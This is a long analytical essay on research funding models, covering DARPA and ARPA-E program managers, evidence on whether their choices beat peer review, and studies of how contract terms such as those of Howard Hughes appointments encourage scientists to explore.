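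A program usually ends after three to six years, and then someone else, perhaps a military service or a company, must take up the result. Ranka estimates that only 5 to 10% of programs meet their goals and reach users.

### ARPANET

ARPANET, the computer network that grew into the internet, shows that a decision at the agency could involve very few people. In 1966 Robert Taylor took charge of the computing office at ARPA, as DARPA was then called. According to History of Computer Communications' *Robert Taylor*, Taylor had three terminals in his office, each linked to a different ARPA-funded computer system, and the systems could not connect to one another.

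Taylor took the problem to the agency's director, Charles Herzfeld. In an interview archived by the Computer History Museum (2017), Taylor recalled that they talked for about 15 minutes, then Herzfeld took roughly $1 million from another ARPA project and told him to go ahead. In Net Affair's *Charles Herzfeld*, Herzfeld objected that this version is incomplete because he had already heard of the idea, but he agreed about the money. He explained that a director can always pay for an exciting project by canceling a less exciting one.

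Taylor wanted Larry Roberts, who had experimented with networks at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to run the project. Roberts refused repeatedly until Taylor appealed to his boss. The research groups that the network would connect did not want to spend 10 to 15 percent of their budgets on something that would let outsiders use their computers. Roberts told them they would get no more money for computing unless they cooperated, according to History of Computer Communications' *The RFQ and Bidding*.

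In July 1968 ARPA invited companies to bid on a network of four sites that could grow to 35. ARPA described what the network should do but left the bidders to work out how. Twelve firms responded, but IBM and AT&T did not. The two finalists were Raytheon, a large defense contractor, and Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN), a much smaller research company.

Accounts differ on who chose BBN. Azoulay and colleagues, following the historian Leslie Berlin, credit Taylor, who thought BBN's team was a better cultural fit. Roberts calls it "my final decision" in *Bolt Beranek and Newman*, from History of Computer Communications. He thought BBN's and Raytheon's proposals were equally good, but he doubted that Raytheon, with its many layers of managers, would keep to the schedule. Taylor was Roberts's superior, so both men may have had a part in the choice. In either account, one or two officials broke a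 tie by judging how a group of people would work together, which a panel that scores written proposals can hardly do.

BBN delivered the first machine to UCLA on August 30, 1969, and the other three by the end of the year, according to Living Internet. The choice of BBN looks good in hindsight, though we cannot know how Raytheon would have done. Personal ties may also have influenced the choice. The core of BBN's team had worked at Lincoln Laboratory, as Roberts had, and a computer designer had recommended the team's leader, Frank Heart, to Taylor the year before the bidding. An official with this much freedom can use what he knows about people, but he can also favor his friends, and outsiders may be unable to tell which he has done.

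ARPANET was an easy case in that ARPA could more or less order the first users to join, because it was already paying for the computers that the network would connect.

### Four elements that may only work together

Azoulay and colleagues identify four elements of the ARPA model, and all of them appear in the ARPANET story.

1. Flexible organization. The agency stands apart from the military services, its director reports to the top of the department, and it can hire people and sign contracts outside many of the usual government rules. Herzfeld could move $1 million after one conversation.
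2. Bottom-up program design. Ideas for programs come from the managers, as the network came from Taylor.
3. Discretion in selection. The manager decides which teams to fund and does not have to follow the scores of outside reviewers.
4. Active management. The manager keeps control after the work has begun and can change its goals, budget and schedule.

Azoulay and colleagues suspect that all four elements work well only together, because each depends on the same talented and independent person. Someone who has designed a program is better prepared to choose its projects, and will probably expect to. Economists call practices complementary when adopting one increases the benefit of adopting another.

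A made-up example shows how selection and active management could complement each other. Suppose a safe project costs $3 million over three years and reliably yields $4 million in benefits, a gain of $1 million. A risky project costs the same and has a 10 percent chance of yielding $30 million, so on average it only breaks even. A manager who used her discretion to pick risky projects would make the agency worse off. But suppose she reviews every project after a year and ends two-thirds of those that are going to fail, saving $2 million on each. The average gain from a risky project rises to $1.2 million, making it the better choice. This depends on accurate reviews. If she also ended a third of the projects that were going to succeed, the average gain would fall to about $0.3 million, and the safe project would again be the better choice.

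The hypothesis is plausible but had not been tested when it was proposed. The memo from the Federation of American Scientists makes a similar claim about a somewhat different list (purpose, independence, legal powers and leadership) and warns founders of new agencies not to adopt only the easy parts. DARPA's history is slight evidence against a fixed bundle, because the agency has changed a great deal in how actively it manages.

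### Backing people or enforcing milestones

President Eisenhower's government created ARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union surprised the United States by launching the first satellite. Its first large task was the space program, which it soon handed to NASA and the military services. Jack Ruina, an electrical engineer who became director in 1961, turned ARPA toward long-term research. He valued scientific quality above immediate military use and left his managers largely alone. Erica Fuchs describes in *Rethinking the Role of the State in Technology Development* (2010) how the Vietnam War ended this period. Congress briefly restricted military research money to work with a direct military purpose, and in 1972 the agency added "Defense" to its name. George Heilmeier, the director from 1975 to 1977, reviewed the agency's programs to make sure each had concrete deliverables and milestones.

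Heilmeier also left behind a set of questions that managers still have to answer for every proposed program. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight, which amount to these:

1. What do you want to achieve, in plain language?
2. How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it work?
4. Who will care if it works, and what will change for them?
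5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which tests, halfway and at the end, will show whether it has worked?

Fuchs lists six questions from Heilmeier's own time, half of them about how to measure progress. The health agency ARPA-H has added its own questions, including one about fair access for patients, according to the University of Rochester's *ARPA-H Heilmeier Catechism* (2024). Ranka, who used the questions for years, thinks they can expose a badly planned program but cannot predict whether a well-planned one will succeed.

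In the 1990s the agency went back to issuing broad calls for ideas and funding good people. Tony Tether, the director from 2001 to 2008, reversed this again. He tied funding to "go/no-go" reviews, in which a team had to reach a specified technical result, typically within six to nine months, or lose its money. One program, on optical links inside computer chips, gave teams nine months to build and demonstrate working devices, then required them to meet a measurable milestone every six months for the next two years. Many of Tether's calls also barred universities and small startups from leading a bid, so they had to join teams under large companies.

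According to Fuchs, the share of DARPA's money that went to university researchers fell by nearly half under Tether, while the agency's total funding stayed constant. This mattered most in computer science, where DARPA had long been the dominant federal funder. DARPA's support for university computing research fell from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, according to the Computing Research Association. *DARPA Comes Down to Earth* (2005) reports that the agency's total computer science budget rose from $546 million to $583 million over the same years, so the universities' share dropped from 39 to 21 percent.

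These numbers probably exaggerate the change, because Tether's rules turned universities into subcontractors. IEEE Spectrum's *US Defense Dollars for Computer Science Plunge* pointed out that the numbers leave out grants on which a university was a subcontractor. DARPA gave other reasons for the decline, including that research on intelligent software had matured and that more of the work was classified. Many computer scientists still saw a retreat from long-term research. The figures don't show whether the research got worse.

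### Managers as builders of networks

DARPA has changed so much that it is hard to know what its imitators should copy. Fuchs looked for what had stayed the same, using about fifty interviews with managers, company researchers and professors who had worked on four semiconductor technologies between 1992 and 2008, a span that includes most of Tether's term. She concluded that in both periods the managers influenced research largely by connecting people who would otherwise have worked apart.

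One of her cases concerns silicon-germanium, a material for faster chips. In the 1990s Jason Woo of UCLA showed a DARPA manager a graph with two data points, which suggested that adding germanium changed silicon's electrical behavior predictably. The manager told him that two dots don't make a program. Woo faxed him a third the next day and received a small grant. The manager also called Bernard Meyerson at IBM, learned that Meyerson had been looking at the same thing, and gave him about $2 million. The manager already knew of similar work by Eugene Fitzgerald, who founded a startup. Fitzgerald and Meyerson never published or patented anything together, but DARPA required the people it funded to present their results to one another at workshops.

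The manager in this story did not have the original idea, but he knew what several rather secretive groups were doing and could pay them to go further in the same direction. His funding also served as an endorsement. He recalls that it persuaded IBM to invest its own money, and a professor told Fuchs that the National Science Foundation was more willing to support an idea once DARPA had paid for the first stage.

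Under Tether the managers did much the same work, but mostly with large companies and their partners. An industry researcher told Fuchs that this helped, because no company could introduce a new chip technology alone anymore. A professor who had attended one of the workshops complained that the companies were all presenting the same plans.

Fuchs's evidence comes largely from participants, and IBM was already studying silicon-germanium when the manager called, so it might have developed the material anyway. The claim about networks has some independent support. Azoulay and colleagues cite a 2015 study which found that MIT researchers funded by DARPA were more likely to form new collaborations than those funded by other agencies. But a new collaboration is only useful if it leads to better technology, which is much harder to check.

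### When the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues would use the model only under certain conditions. The most demanding is that the mission have quantifiable goals, which managers can break into smaller goals and track. They considered the National Institutes of Health's BRAIN Initiative a poor fit because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain. Without such a measure, a manager could not tell which projects were on course and would have no fair basis for ending any of them.

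This objection applies to the mission as stated, not to all brain research. DARPA took part in the wider BRAIN Initiative with narrower programs, including one to develop implants that would help people with brain injuries form memories. AI alignment may also suit narrower programs. There is no generally accepted measure of how aligned a system is, but a manager could run a program on detecting harmful behavior that researchers had deliberately trained into a model, and count how often each team found it. She would still have to ask whether the successful methods also work on harmful behavior that nobody put there deliberately.

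The technology should also be young. As people put more effort into a technology, its performance often follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its limits. Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits the beginning of the curve, when a technology exists but few people have explored it. Companies can usually improve an established product without such a risky approach, and pure basic research has no intended use for a manager to work backward from.

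Finally, they look for obstacles that keep research from moving out of the laboratory and into use. Private investors often avoid new energy technologies because these need a lot of capital and have to compete with established suppliers as soon as they reach the market. New drugs have an easier path because a startup can run the early trials and then sell itself to a larger firm.

DARPA also benefits from having a rich customer in the military. Azoulay and colleagues nevertheless consider its clear mission more important, since DARPA still influences computer chips even though the military now buys only a small share of the world's supply. Elliott similarly says that HSARPA, the Department of Homeland Security's version of DARPA, collapsed largely because it had no clear mission.

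### Talent, accountability and memory

An agency that gives its managers so much freedom depends heavily on whom it hires. Elliott says that DARPA traditionally looked for ambition, big ideas and an ability to communicate, and gave little thought to management experience. He counts overcommitting himself among his mistakes. He found that a manager with eight programs starts to overlook things, however good the support staff.

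It is also difficult to hold managers responsible for results. A program director at ARPA-E typically has a 36-month contract and may spend the first 18 months designing a program whose projects last three years, in which case the projects will finish at least 18 months after her contract ends. Azoulay and colleagues observe that the program's success or failure need not affect her next job, although her reputation among other researchers provides an informal check. Ranka adds that DARPA faults a manager for misunderstanding the problem, choosing poor measures of progress or ignoring the risks, but does not regard a program as a failure merely because the problem turned out to be too hard. This standard sensibly encourages managers to take risks, but outsiders may be unable to tell whether a manager who attempted something impossible did so carefully.

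DARPA replaces about a fifth of its program managers every year. New managers bring new ideas, and a short term gives them a reason to hurry, but departing managers take with them much of what they learned about which teams were reliable and why earlier attempts failed. Their successors inherit projects they did not choose. Some of the culture survives because new managers have to pitch their programs to experienced colleagues, and because former managers stay in touch. Rules seem to last longer than the reasons for them. Elliott describes how procedures accumulate until they contradict one another, and how it may take decades before anyone removes them. He would like the agency to write down its basic principles and regularly check its procedures against them.

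## Do program managers choose better than peer review?

An agency that lets one official pick its projects is betting that she will choose better than a panel of outside experts. DARPA does not ask outside experts to review proposals, so there is no record of what they would have chosen. ARPA-E, the energy agency built on the same model, sends every full proposal to outside reviewers and then lets its program directors overrule them. Researchers can use its early records to compare the directors' choices directly with those the reviewers would have made.

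### How well peer review predicts results

*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) traces modern peer review of American research proposals to the Office of Naval Research in the 1940s. When a proposal was at the edge of a grants manager's competence, he would mail it to a colleague and follow up with a phone call. Reviewers have gained much more power since then. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), expert panels score the applications, and the money goes mostly to those with the best scores.

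Li and Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants that NIH made over nearly thirty years. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) summarizes their findings. Grants with peer-review scores one standard deviation worse led to 7 percent fewer publications, 15 percent fewer citations and 14 percent fewer patents. These differences remained after Li and Agha controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, earlier grants and university. The reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals and were not just rewarding famous applicants.

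In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a much less favorable conclusion from the same data. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best 20 percent, because NIH now has to turn down most applications, including many good ones. Within that group, the scores were poor predictors of which grants would be more productive. *Research Funding*, a 2016 article that argues for awarding grants partly by lottery, calls these predictions scarcely better than chance. It also cites two smaller studies of NIH grants with similar results.

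Both findings can be right. Suppose scores and results have a correlation of 0.3 across all applicants, so that scores account for 9 percent of the variation in results. Among the top fifth of applicants, scores differ much less, so the correlation falls to about 0.15 and scores account for only about 2 percent of the variation. Panels may therefore be fairly good at weeding out weak proposals but nearly useless for ranking strong ones. Neither study covers the applications that NIH rejected, so we cannot tell from them how many good ideas the panels turned down.

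Critics of peer review suspect that panels are especially likely to reject novel ideas. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) tested this by randomly assigning reviewers to research proposals. According to the National Academies, the reviewers gave systematically lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. This pattern suggested that they had trouble judging new ideas rather than that they were protecting their own interests. A low score for a novel proposal is only a mistake if the proposal is better than it looks, which can't be determined from the scores alone. But Goldstein and Kearney point to several studies in which high-impact research tended to be unusually novel. A funder that hopes for a few big successes therefore has more reason to worry about this bias than one that wants a steady flow of papers.

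### How ARPA-E's directors choose

Applicants to an ARPA-E program usually begin with a short concept paper. By the end of 2015 the agency had received 10,227 of these and had encouraged about a fifth of the applicants to write a full proposal. Typically three outside experts then score each proposal from 1 to 5 on expected impact, technical merit, the team's qualifications and the management plan. Applicants can reply to the reviewers' criticisms. The program director reads everything and recommends which projects to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

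Goldstein and Kearney analyzed 1,216 full proposals from programs with a specific technical aim. The program directors selected 31 percent of them. A proposal with a mean reviewer score one point higher than another's in the same program was 19 percentage points more likely to be selected. If the directors had funded the proposals with the highest mean scores, the difference would have been about 47 percentage points. The mean score and the program together explained only 13 percent of the variation in which proposals were selected.

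The directors' choices followed the highest score a proposal received much more closely than the lowest. When Goldstein and Kearney considered both at once, an extra point on the highest score raised the chance of selection by 16 percentage points, and the lowest score made no detectable difference. A proposal with scores of 5, 3 and 1 has the same mean as one with three 3s, but a director was more likely to fund it because it had a champion, a reviewer who thought it was excellent. At a given mean score, the directors also tended to pick proposals whose scores varied more. When Goldstein and Kearney dropped the proposals with fewer than three reviews, this result lost its statistical significance, but the preference for a high top score became stronger.

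Several directors said in interviews that they ignored the scores and read the reviewers' comments instead, so Goldstein and Kearney searched the comments for fifteen adjectives. Only "creative" predicted selection after they accounted for the mean score. This evidence is weaker because the word appeared in only 2 percent of reviews, and because even if none of the fifteen words mattered, at least one would pass the same strict statistical test roughly 14 percent of the time.

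ARPA-E reviewers who called a proposal "innovative" or "risky" in their comments tended to give it a higher score, perhaps because the agency had said publicly that it wanted high-risk ideas. Some of peer review's conservatism toward new ideas may therefore come from what funders ask reviewers to look for.

These results are all correlations, so a director may have formed her own opinion from the proposal and happened to agree with its most enthusiastic reviewer.

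### A program for car batteries

In 2010 ARPA-E called for a new generation of batteries for electric cars. It wanted a complete battery system to store at least 200 watt-hours per kilogram and cost no more than $250 per kilowatt-hour. Lithium-ion systems typically cost $800 to $1,200 per kilowatt-hour at the time. The agency received 74 full proposals, and the program director selected nine.

Goldstein and Kearney ranked the 74 proposals by mean score and treated the top nine as the ones a panel might have chosen. The director chose proposals from across the range of scores, including some outside the top nine. The same was true when Goldstein and Kearney ranked the proposals by their highest scores and then by their lowest: each time, some of the director's choices fell outside the top nine.

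One likely reason is that the director was choosing a set of projects. The program funded new materials for one of the battery's electrodes, new manufacturing processes and batteries that did not use lithium. If the nine best-scoring proposals had all been versions of the same electrode, funding them would have been nearly the same bet nine times. An individual reviewer could hardly have noticed this, because the median reviewer in Goldstein and Kearney's data wrote only six reviews. The director's advantage came from seeing all the proposals and did not require better judgment about any one of them, so a panel that read all 74 and chose nine together could have had it too.

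According to the National Academies, 60 percent of the battery projects had produced a patent by 2017, when most ARPA-E programs had produced none. Battery systems for cars now cost far less than $250 per kilowatt-hour. But an August 2026 article in Grist attributes the fall in prices to China's heavy investment in manufacturing, so the fall is not evidence that the director chose well.

### Did the low-scoring projects do worse?

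Goldstein and Kearney applied the same kind of cutoff to 165 projects that had finished by the end of 2015, at a total cost of $393 million. They found that 55 percent had a mean score below the cutoff for their program. If the directors had chosen proposals at random, the figure would have been close to 69 percent, so judged by scores alone, their choices were closer to a lottery than to a ranking. The National Academies, using data that Goldstein and Kearney had analyzed for them, reported that directors chose 49 percent of projects despite low scores. The share ranged from about 30 percent in some programs to 91 percent in another, so some directors may have overruled the reviewers much more often than others.

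Goldstein and Kearney then compared the results of projects above and below the line, allowing for differences in program, budget and type of organization. "Market engagement" in the table means a project led to an outcome such as private investment, a new company or a commercial product. The last column gives approximate 95 percent ranges calculated from their standard errors.

| Result by the end of the study | Share of all projects | Difference for low-scoring projects (percentage points) | Range consistent with the data |
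|---|---|---|---|
| At least one publication | 45% | −5.5 | −20 to +9 |
| At least one patent application | 42% | +2.6 | −20 to +25 |
| Market engagement | 32% | +3.1 | −14 to +20 |
| Any of the three | 75% | +4.2 | −10 to +18 |
| All three | 8% | −1.6 | −16 to +13 |

The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others on every measure, but the estimates are imprecise. The true difference in patent applications could be as much as 20 percentage points in one direction or 25 in the other, which is a lot when only 42 percent of projects applied for a patent. Goldstein and Kearney found no evidence that overruling the reviewers led to worse results, but they could have missed a fairly large effect.

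Goldstein and Kearney did find a penalty when they ranked the projects by lowest score instead of mean score. Projects below the cutoff were 14 percentage points less likely to lead to a patent application, and weaker evidence suggested they were less likely to produce any result. Goldstein and Kearney made fifteen comparisons of this kind, so one or two such differences could easily be due to chance. Still, at least one reviewer disliked each of these projects, and the directors seem to have paid little attention to such reviewers. The pattern is worth checking in the agency's later projects.

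Even equal results would not show that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have, because Goldstein and Kearney had no data on the high-scoring proposals the directors passed over. Suppose the directors fund 100 projects, 55 of them with low scores, and 40 percent of each group succeed, for a total of 40 successes. Replacing the 55 low-scoring projects with high-scoring proposals they passed over would have produced about 46 successes if 50 percent of those proposals had succeeded, but only about 35 if 30 percent had. The records of the funded projects would be the same in both cases.

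Giving managers discretion can make choices worse. In a 2015 hiring study by Hoffman and colleagues, which the National Academies mention, employees whom managers had hired despite low test scores tended to leave sooner than those with higher scores.

ARPA-E could settle the matter by funding some of the high-scoring proposals that its directors reject and comparing them with the low-scoring ones they choose. It would need about 390 projects in each group to have a good chance of detecting a 10-point difference in patent applications. At the average cost of $2.4 million, the 780 projects would cost roughly $1.9 billion, several years of the agency's budget, although it would fund the directors' choices anyway.

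Program directors manage projects as well as choosing them, so good management might have rescued some poor choices. The National Academies found that at least 45 percent of projects had milestones added or removed, and that the average project received an extra $200,000 and six more months. This help apparently did not have to come from the person who chose the project, since about 70 percent of projects changed program directors at least once and the National Academies found no sign that the change harmed them. That finding is mildly reassuring, given the rapid turnover at such agencies.

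However, the directors rarely stopped a project. Only 25 of 440 completed projects (about 6 percent) ended early, although Azoulay and colleagues expected the benefits of risky choices to come mainly from stopping projects. ARPA-E seems to have relied much more on adjusting projects than on ending them, and nobody has shown whether this saved enough money to justify the risks.

### ARPA-E against other parts of the Energy Department

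The National Academies compared ARPA-E as a whole with two larger parts of the Energy Department, the Office of Science, which funds mostly basic research, and the Office of Energy Efficiency and Renewable Energy, which funds applied work. By then, 13 percent of ARPA-E's awards had led to a patent, compared with 2 percent at the Office of Science and 5 percent at the renewable energy office. ARPA-E had spent $8.2 million per patent, compared with $18.1 million at the Office of Science and $28.4 million at the renewable energy office. After adjusting for size and length, ARPA-E's awards also led to scientific papers as often as the Office of Science's awards did.

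In *Simultaneous Pursuit of Discovery and Invention in the US Department of Energy*, Goldstein and Narayanamurti (2018) examined nearly 4,000 awards that the department made from 2010 to 2015, mostly to companies and universities, to see which had produced both a paper and a patent. In an earlier version, they reported that the odds of producing both were at least five times as high for an ARPA-E award as for similar awards elsewhere in the department. One would hope for this result from the use-inspired research that Stokes associated with Pasteur. It also counts against the worry that an agency with practical targets will neglect discovery.

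These comparisons are weaker evidence about how to choose projects. The Office of Science does not aim to produce inventions, so a low patent rate is hardly a failure. ARPA-E also differs from both offices in how it hires, designs programs and manages projects, and any of these differences could account for its results. Patents may be a particularly poor measure here, because ARPA-E celebrates them and its directors can encourage teams to apply for more.

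### Startups and rejected applicants

Small companies offer a better test because we can compare them with similar companies that did not receive the money. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 startups that won ARPA-E awards in 2010 and compared them with three other groups among 1,287 young American cleantech companies. One group had applied to ARPA-E unsuccessfully, another had received money from the renewable energy office, and the rest had done neither.

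The winners later filed successful patent applications at about twice the rate of similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), after accounting for each company's age, field, earlier patents and earlier investment. Companies funded by the renewable energy office had no such advantage, so public money alone probably does not explain the difference. But Goldstein and colleagues could not tell whether ARPA-E had made its startups more inventive or had picked startups that would have been more inventive anyway. The second possibility would also be to the directors' credit, since it would mean they could recognize inventive companies in advance.

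The winners were not detectably more likely than similar companies to survive, go public or be acquired, and they did not raise detectably more venture capital. With only 25 companies, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. The venture capital results were consistent with the winners raising anywhere from 30 percent less than similar companies to five times as much.

Compared with the rejected applicants, however, the startups that won ARPA-E awards looked very successful. The rejected startups later raised venture capital at only about a tenth of the rate of other clean technology companies. Comparing winners only with rejected applicants would therefore suggest that an award greatly helps a company attract investors, even though a comparison with similar companies in general shows no clear effect.

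The two groups also differed from the start. Before 2010, 56 percent of the winners had raised venture capital, compared with 18 percent of the rejected applicants. The winners were also more likely to have filed a patent (56 percent versus 38 percent). Goldstein and colleagues adjusted for these differences but could not adjust for whatever else the program directors had noticed. The rejected startups were not typical of rejected applicants, because they came from a list of promising applicants that ARPA-E had published to help them find other support. Perhaps companies with unusually risky or expensive plans apply to ARPA-E, and an award helps them catch up with the rest of the industry.

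### The 2026 evaluation

In 2017 the National Academies had little data on whether ARPA-E had changed energy technology, and they warned against pressing the agency for quick successes, according to SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy. They published a second evaluation in August 2026, nearly seventeen years after the agency began making awards. *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns* (Hiar, 2026) reports that ARPA-E had by then given more than $4.2 billion to over 1,700 projects. Those projects had led to at least 173 companies, which had raised a further $15.2 billion from private investors. Grist adds that the awards had led to more than 1,400 patents, and that about 40 percent of them had encouraged other companies to enter the same area.

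These totals are impressive, but they do not show how much the companies would have raised without ARPA-E. The evaluation mainly compares award winners with rejected applicants. The winners had more patents and more follow-on funding in later years, according to the National Academies' own announcement, *ARPA-E Plays Unique and Valuable Role in Energy Innovation* (Lowry, 2026). The 2020 study of startups gives a reason for caution, because winners in that study had a funding advantage only over rejected applicants. The new comparison covers many more years, but it cannot by itself show how much of the difference the award caused.

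The people who evaluated ARPA-E also had some ties to it. The agency paid for the 2026 evaluation, and the National Academies disclosed conflicts of interest for two committee members. One advises an investment firm that has backed technologies funded by ARPA-E, and the other supervises researchers who receive ARPA-E money. Kearney invests through a firm that supports some ARPA-E companies. These ties don't show that the findings are wrong, and people without such ties may know too little about the agency to evaluate it. But Goldstein also worked on most of the earlier studies, so those studies don't count as several independent confirmations.

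The most useful new finding is that the agency has changed whom it hires as program directors. The first evaluation counted 32 directors, about a third of whom had worked only in industry before joining. Lowry reports that over time the agency has moved toward hiring people late in their careers and people from national laboratories, and away from people with only industry experience. A large majority of today's directors have never worked at a startup. The committee recommended recruiting from a wider range of backgrounds and career stages, and judging performance in ways that reward taking risks.

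The directors often had much the same careers as the reviewers they overruled, so their willingness to back a proposal that two reviewers disliked may have come less from special insight than from a short appointment, an agency that wanted risk and the knowledge that nobody would punish them for a failure. We don't know whether people near the end of a long career in a government laboratory would choose as boldly. Goldstein and Kearney's records end in 2015, so we cannot tell from them how often current directors overrule reviewers.

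## Do researchers do better when they are free to choose their own path?

ARPA-E's program directors could take risks partly because nobody punished them when a project failed. Researchers rarely have that protection. A scientist who spends three years on an idea that fails may lose her grant and then her laboratory, so she has good reason to propose something that will probably work. Some funders try to remove this pressure by choosing good people, paying them for a long time and letting them decide what to study.

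### Why a good contract may forgive an early failure

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) worked out how an employer should pay a worker to try something new. In his model, the worker has two periods. In each one, the worker uses a known method, tries a new one, or does very little, and then either succeeds or fails. The employer sees the result but not which option the worker chose.

Suppose the known method succeeds half the time, while the new method has a 40 percent chance of always working and otherwise never works. For a single period, the known method is the better bet. But over two periods, a worker who starts with the new method learns whether it works, and can then use it again or go back to the known one. On average he will have 0.4 + 0.4 + (0.6 × 0.5) = 1.1 successes, compared with 1.0 if he uses the known method twice. Exploring is therefore worthwhile here, even though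 it raises the chance of failure in the first period from 50 to 60 percent.

| Results in the two periods | Worker tries the new method first | Worker uses the known method twice |
|---|---|---|
| Success, then success | 40% | 25% |
| Success, then failure | 0% | 25% |
| Failure, then success | 30% | 25% |
| Failure, then failure | 30% | 25% |

The employer should not pay a bonus for early success, because the known method is more likely to produce it (50 percent against 40). Two successes in a row are the best sign that the worker explored, so they should earn the largest reward. She should also pay for a success that follows a failure, or he will have no reason to keep trying after a bad start. She should pay nothing for a success followed by a failure, because in this example that order proves he never tried the new method.

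If the new method is much more likely than the known one to fail at first, an early failure can be even better evidence of exploration than two successes. Manso shows that the best contract may then pay for early failure. The employer must still offer a large reward for long-term success, because an employee could collect the failure payment by doing nothing.

She also has to commit in advance. With a separate contract for each period, she can reward early success, which favors the known method, or early failure, which favors idleness. Manso finds that such short contracts always make exploration more expensive and sometimes impossible. The threat of dismissal helps if the worker's main temptation is to be lazy and hurts if it is to play safe. In *Incentives for Innovation* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2008), he gives academic tenure as an example of protection that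 encourages exploration.

Manso's ideal contract is much stricter than complete freedom, because the worker eventually has to succeed to be paid well. Manso also assumes that the employer wants exploration, and the model can't be used to judge whether a particular new method is worth trying.

### A test with lemonade

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested the theory on people running a simulated lemonade stand. In each of 20 rounds, a participant chose a location, a price, a color, and amounts of sugar and lemon, from more than six million possible combinations. A letter from the "previous manager" recommended a decent strategy for the business district and admitted that he had never tried selling anywhere else. The school was the most profitable location, but only with a very different recipe and a lower price.

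Ederer and Manso assigned people to five pay schemes at random.

| Pay scheme | Participants | Selling at the school in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds | 47 | 80% |
| The same, but the game ends after round 10 if profits are low | 71 | 45% |
| The same, with compensation if the game ends early | 78 | 65% |

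People who earned nothing in the first ten rounds but a share of the profits later tried locations outside the business district in 82 percent of those first ten rounds, compared with 51 percent for people who earned a share throughout. They also made the highest average profit over the whole game. Exploring couldn't reduce the pay of people on a fixed wage either, but they explored less carefully. Only 55 percent of them kept good records of what they had tried, compared with 82 percent of those who would later earn a share of the profits.

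The figures for the last two schemes leave out people whose game ended early. When Ederer and Manso included everyone, the threat of an early end still made people less likely to find the school, but the benefit of compensation was no longer statistically clear. They also set the profit threshold low enough for people to reach it without exploring. A threshold that only explorers could reach might have had the opposite effect.

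Ederer and Manso's experiment is good evidence that the timing of rewards can change how people search. But their game lasted about an hour, and they had designed it with something better to find. A biologist who leaves a productive line of work doesn't know whether a better one exists.

### The Howard Hughes investigators

An appointment from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute is probably the closest thing in real science to Manso's contract. *Funding Breakthrough Research at the National Institutes of Health* (Azoulay, 2015) compares its terms with those of the R01, the standard NIH grant. An R01 supports a particular project for three to five years, and the money stops if the scientist fails to renew it. Hughes appointed people for five years and encouraged them to change direction when an idea failed. The first review was lenient and the second demanding, and anyone who lost the appointment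 received two more years of money while they looked for other support. In 2018 Hughes lengthened the first term to seven years, worth about $8 million per scientist, according to Inside Philanthropy's *The Sweetest Funding Gig for Biomedical Researchers Just Got Even Sweeter*.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, tried to measure the effect of these terms. They compared 73 scientists whom Hughes appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 NIH-funded scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes. They used each scientist's publications, funding and other characteristics to estimate how likely Hughes was to appoint them. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled Hughes appointees, then compared how the two groups' output changed over time.

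By the study's preferred estimate, a Hughes appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Hughes scientists also published 35 percent more flops, meaning papers that received fewer citations than their least cited work from before the appointment. The keywords on their papers changed more, and a wider range of journals cited the papers.

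For three years after the appointment, the two groups produced highly cited papers at about the same rate. The Hughes scientists pulled ahead only after four or five years, so an evaluator who reported after three would have concluded that the program had no effect.

### Did Hughes just pick the right people?

Even before their appointments, the Hughes scientists had published more than twice as many papers in the top 1 percent, on average, as the comparison group. Nintil, a blog that examined the study in detail, doubts that any reweighting could make the two groups equivalent. The formula for predicting whom Hughes would choose explained only 16 percent of the variation. The selection committee also interviewed candidates, so it may have recognized people who were about to do something important.

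Azoulay and colleagues gave three reasons to doubt that selection explained the difference. Universities nominated scientists for Hughes appointments at the time, so adventurous people could not simply put themselves forward. Before the appointments, the two groups worked on equally novel topics. And if the committee had merely picked rising stars, we would not expect those scientists to produce more flops.

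The answer about flops is weaker than it looks. If total output rose by 39 percent and flops by 35 percent, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, which could also happen if a laboratory grew and kept doing the same kind of research. The answer about nominations is also incomplete, because universities knew what Hughes liked and could nominate accordingly. The authors acknowledge that they cannot rule out that the committee was good at spotting people who were ready to move into new areas of research.

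The prestige of the appointment may also explain part of the increase. Grant reported in *The Scientist* on a later study of papers that Hughes scientists had published just before their appointments. These papers went on to receive 12 percent more citations than expected, although the appointment could not have improved them. This is much less than 96 percent, but a 12 percent gain in citations produces a larger percentage gain in the number of highly cited papers. The number of papers above a given citation count is roughly inversely proportional to the square of that count, so 12 percent more citations for every paper would put about 25 percent more of them above a fixed threshold.

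I would therefore not take the 96 percent estimate literally. According to Nintil, a simpler estimate, less vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment, gives 43 percent. The effect might be smaller still after allowing for prestige. Azoulay writes in his 2015 teaching case that he and his coauthors lacked complete data on laboratory budgets, so they could not separate the effect of freedom from that of money. I still guess that the terms helped, mainly because the gains appeared slowly, as Manso's theory predicts, whereas prestige alone should have raised citations at once.

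NIH has its own version, the Pioneer Award, which pays a few scientists generously for five years. In an evaluation of the 35 winners from 2004 to 2006, summarized by Nintil, outside experts rated the winners' best papers well above those of similar scientists on ordinary grants. However, the same money spent on randomly chosen R01 grants would usually have produced more citations in total. Whether the award was worth its cost depends on how much more a breakthrough is worth than several decent papers, and the skewed returns to research suggest that it can be worth a great deal more.

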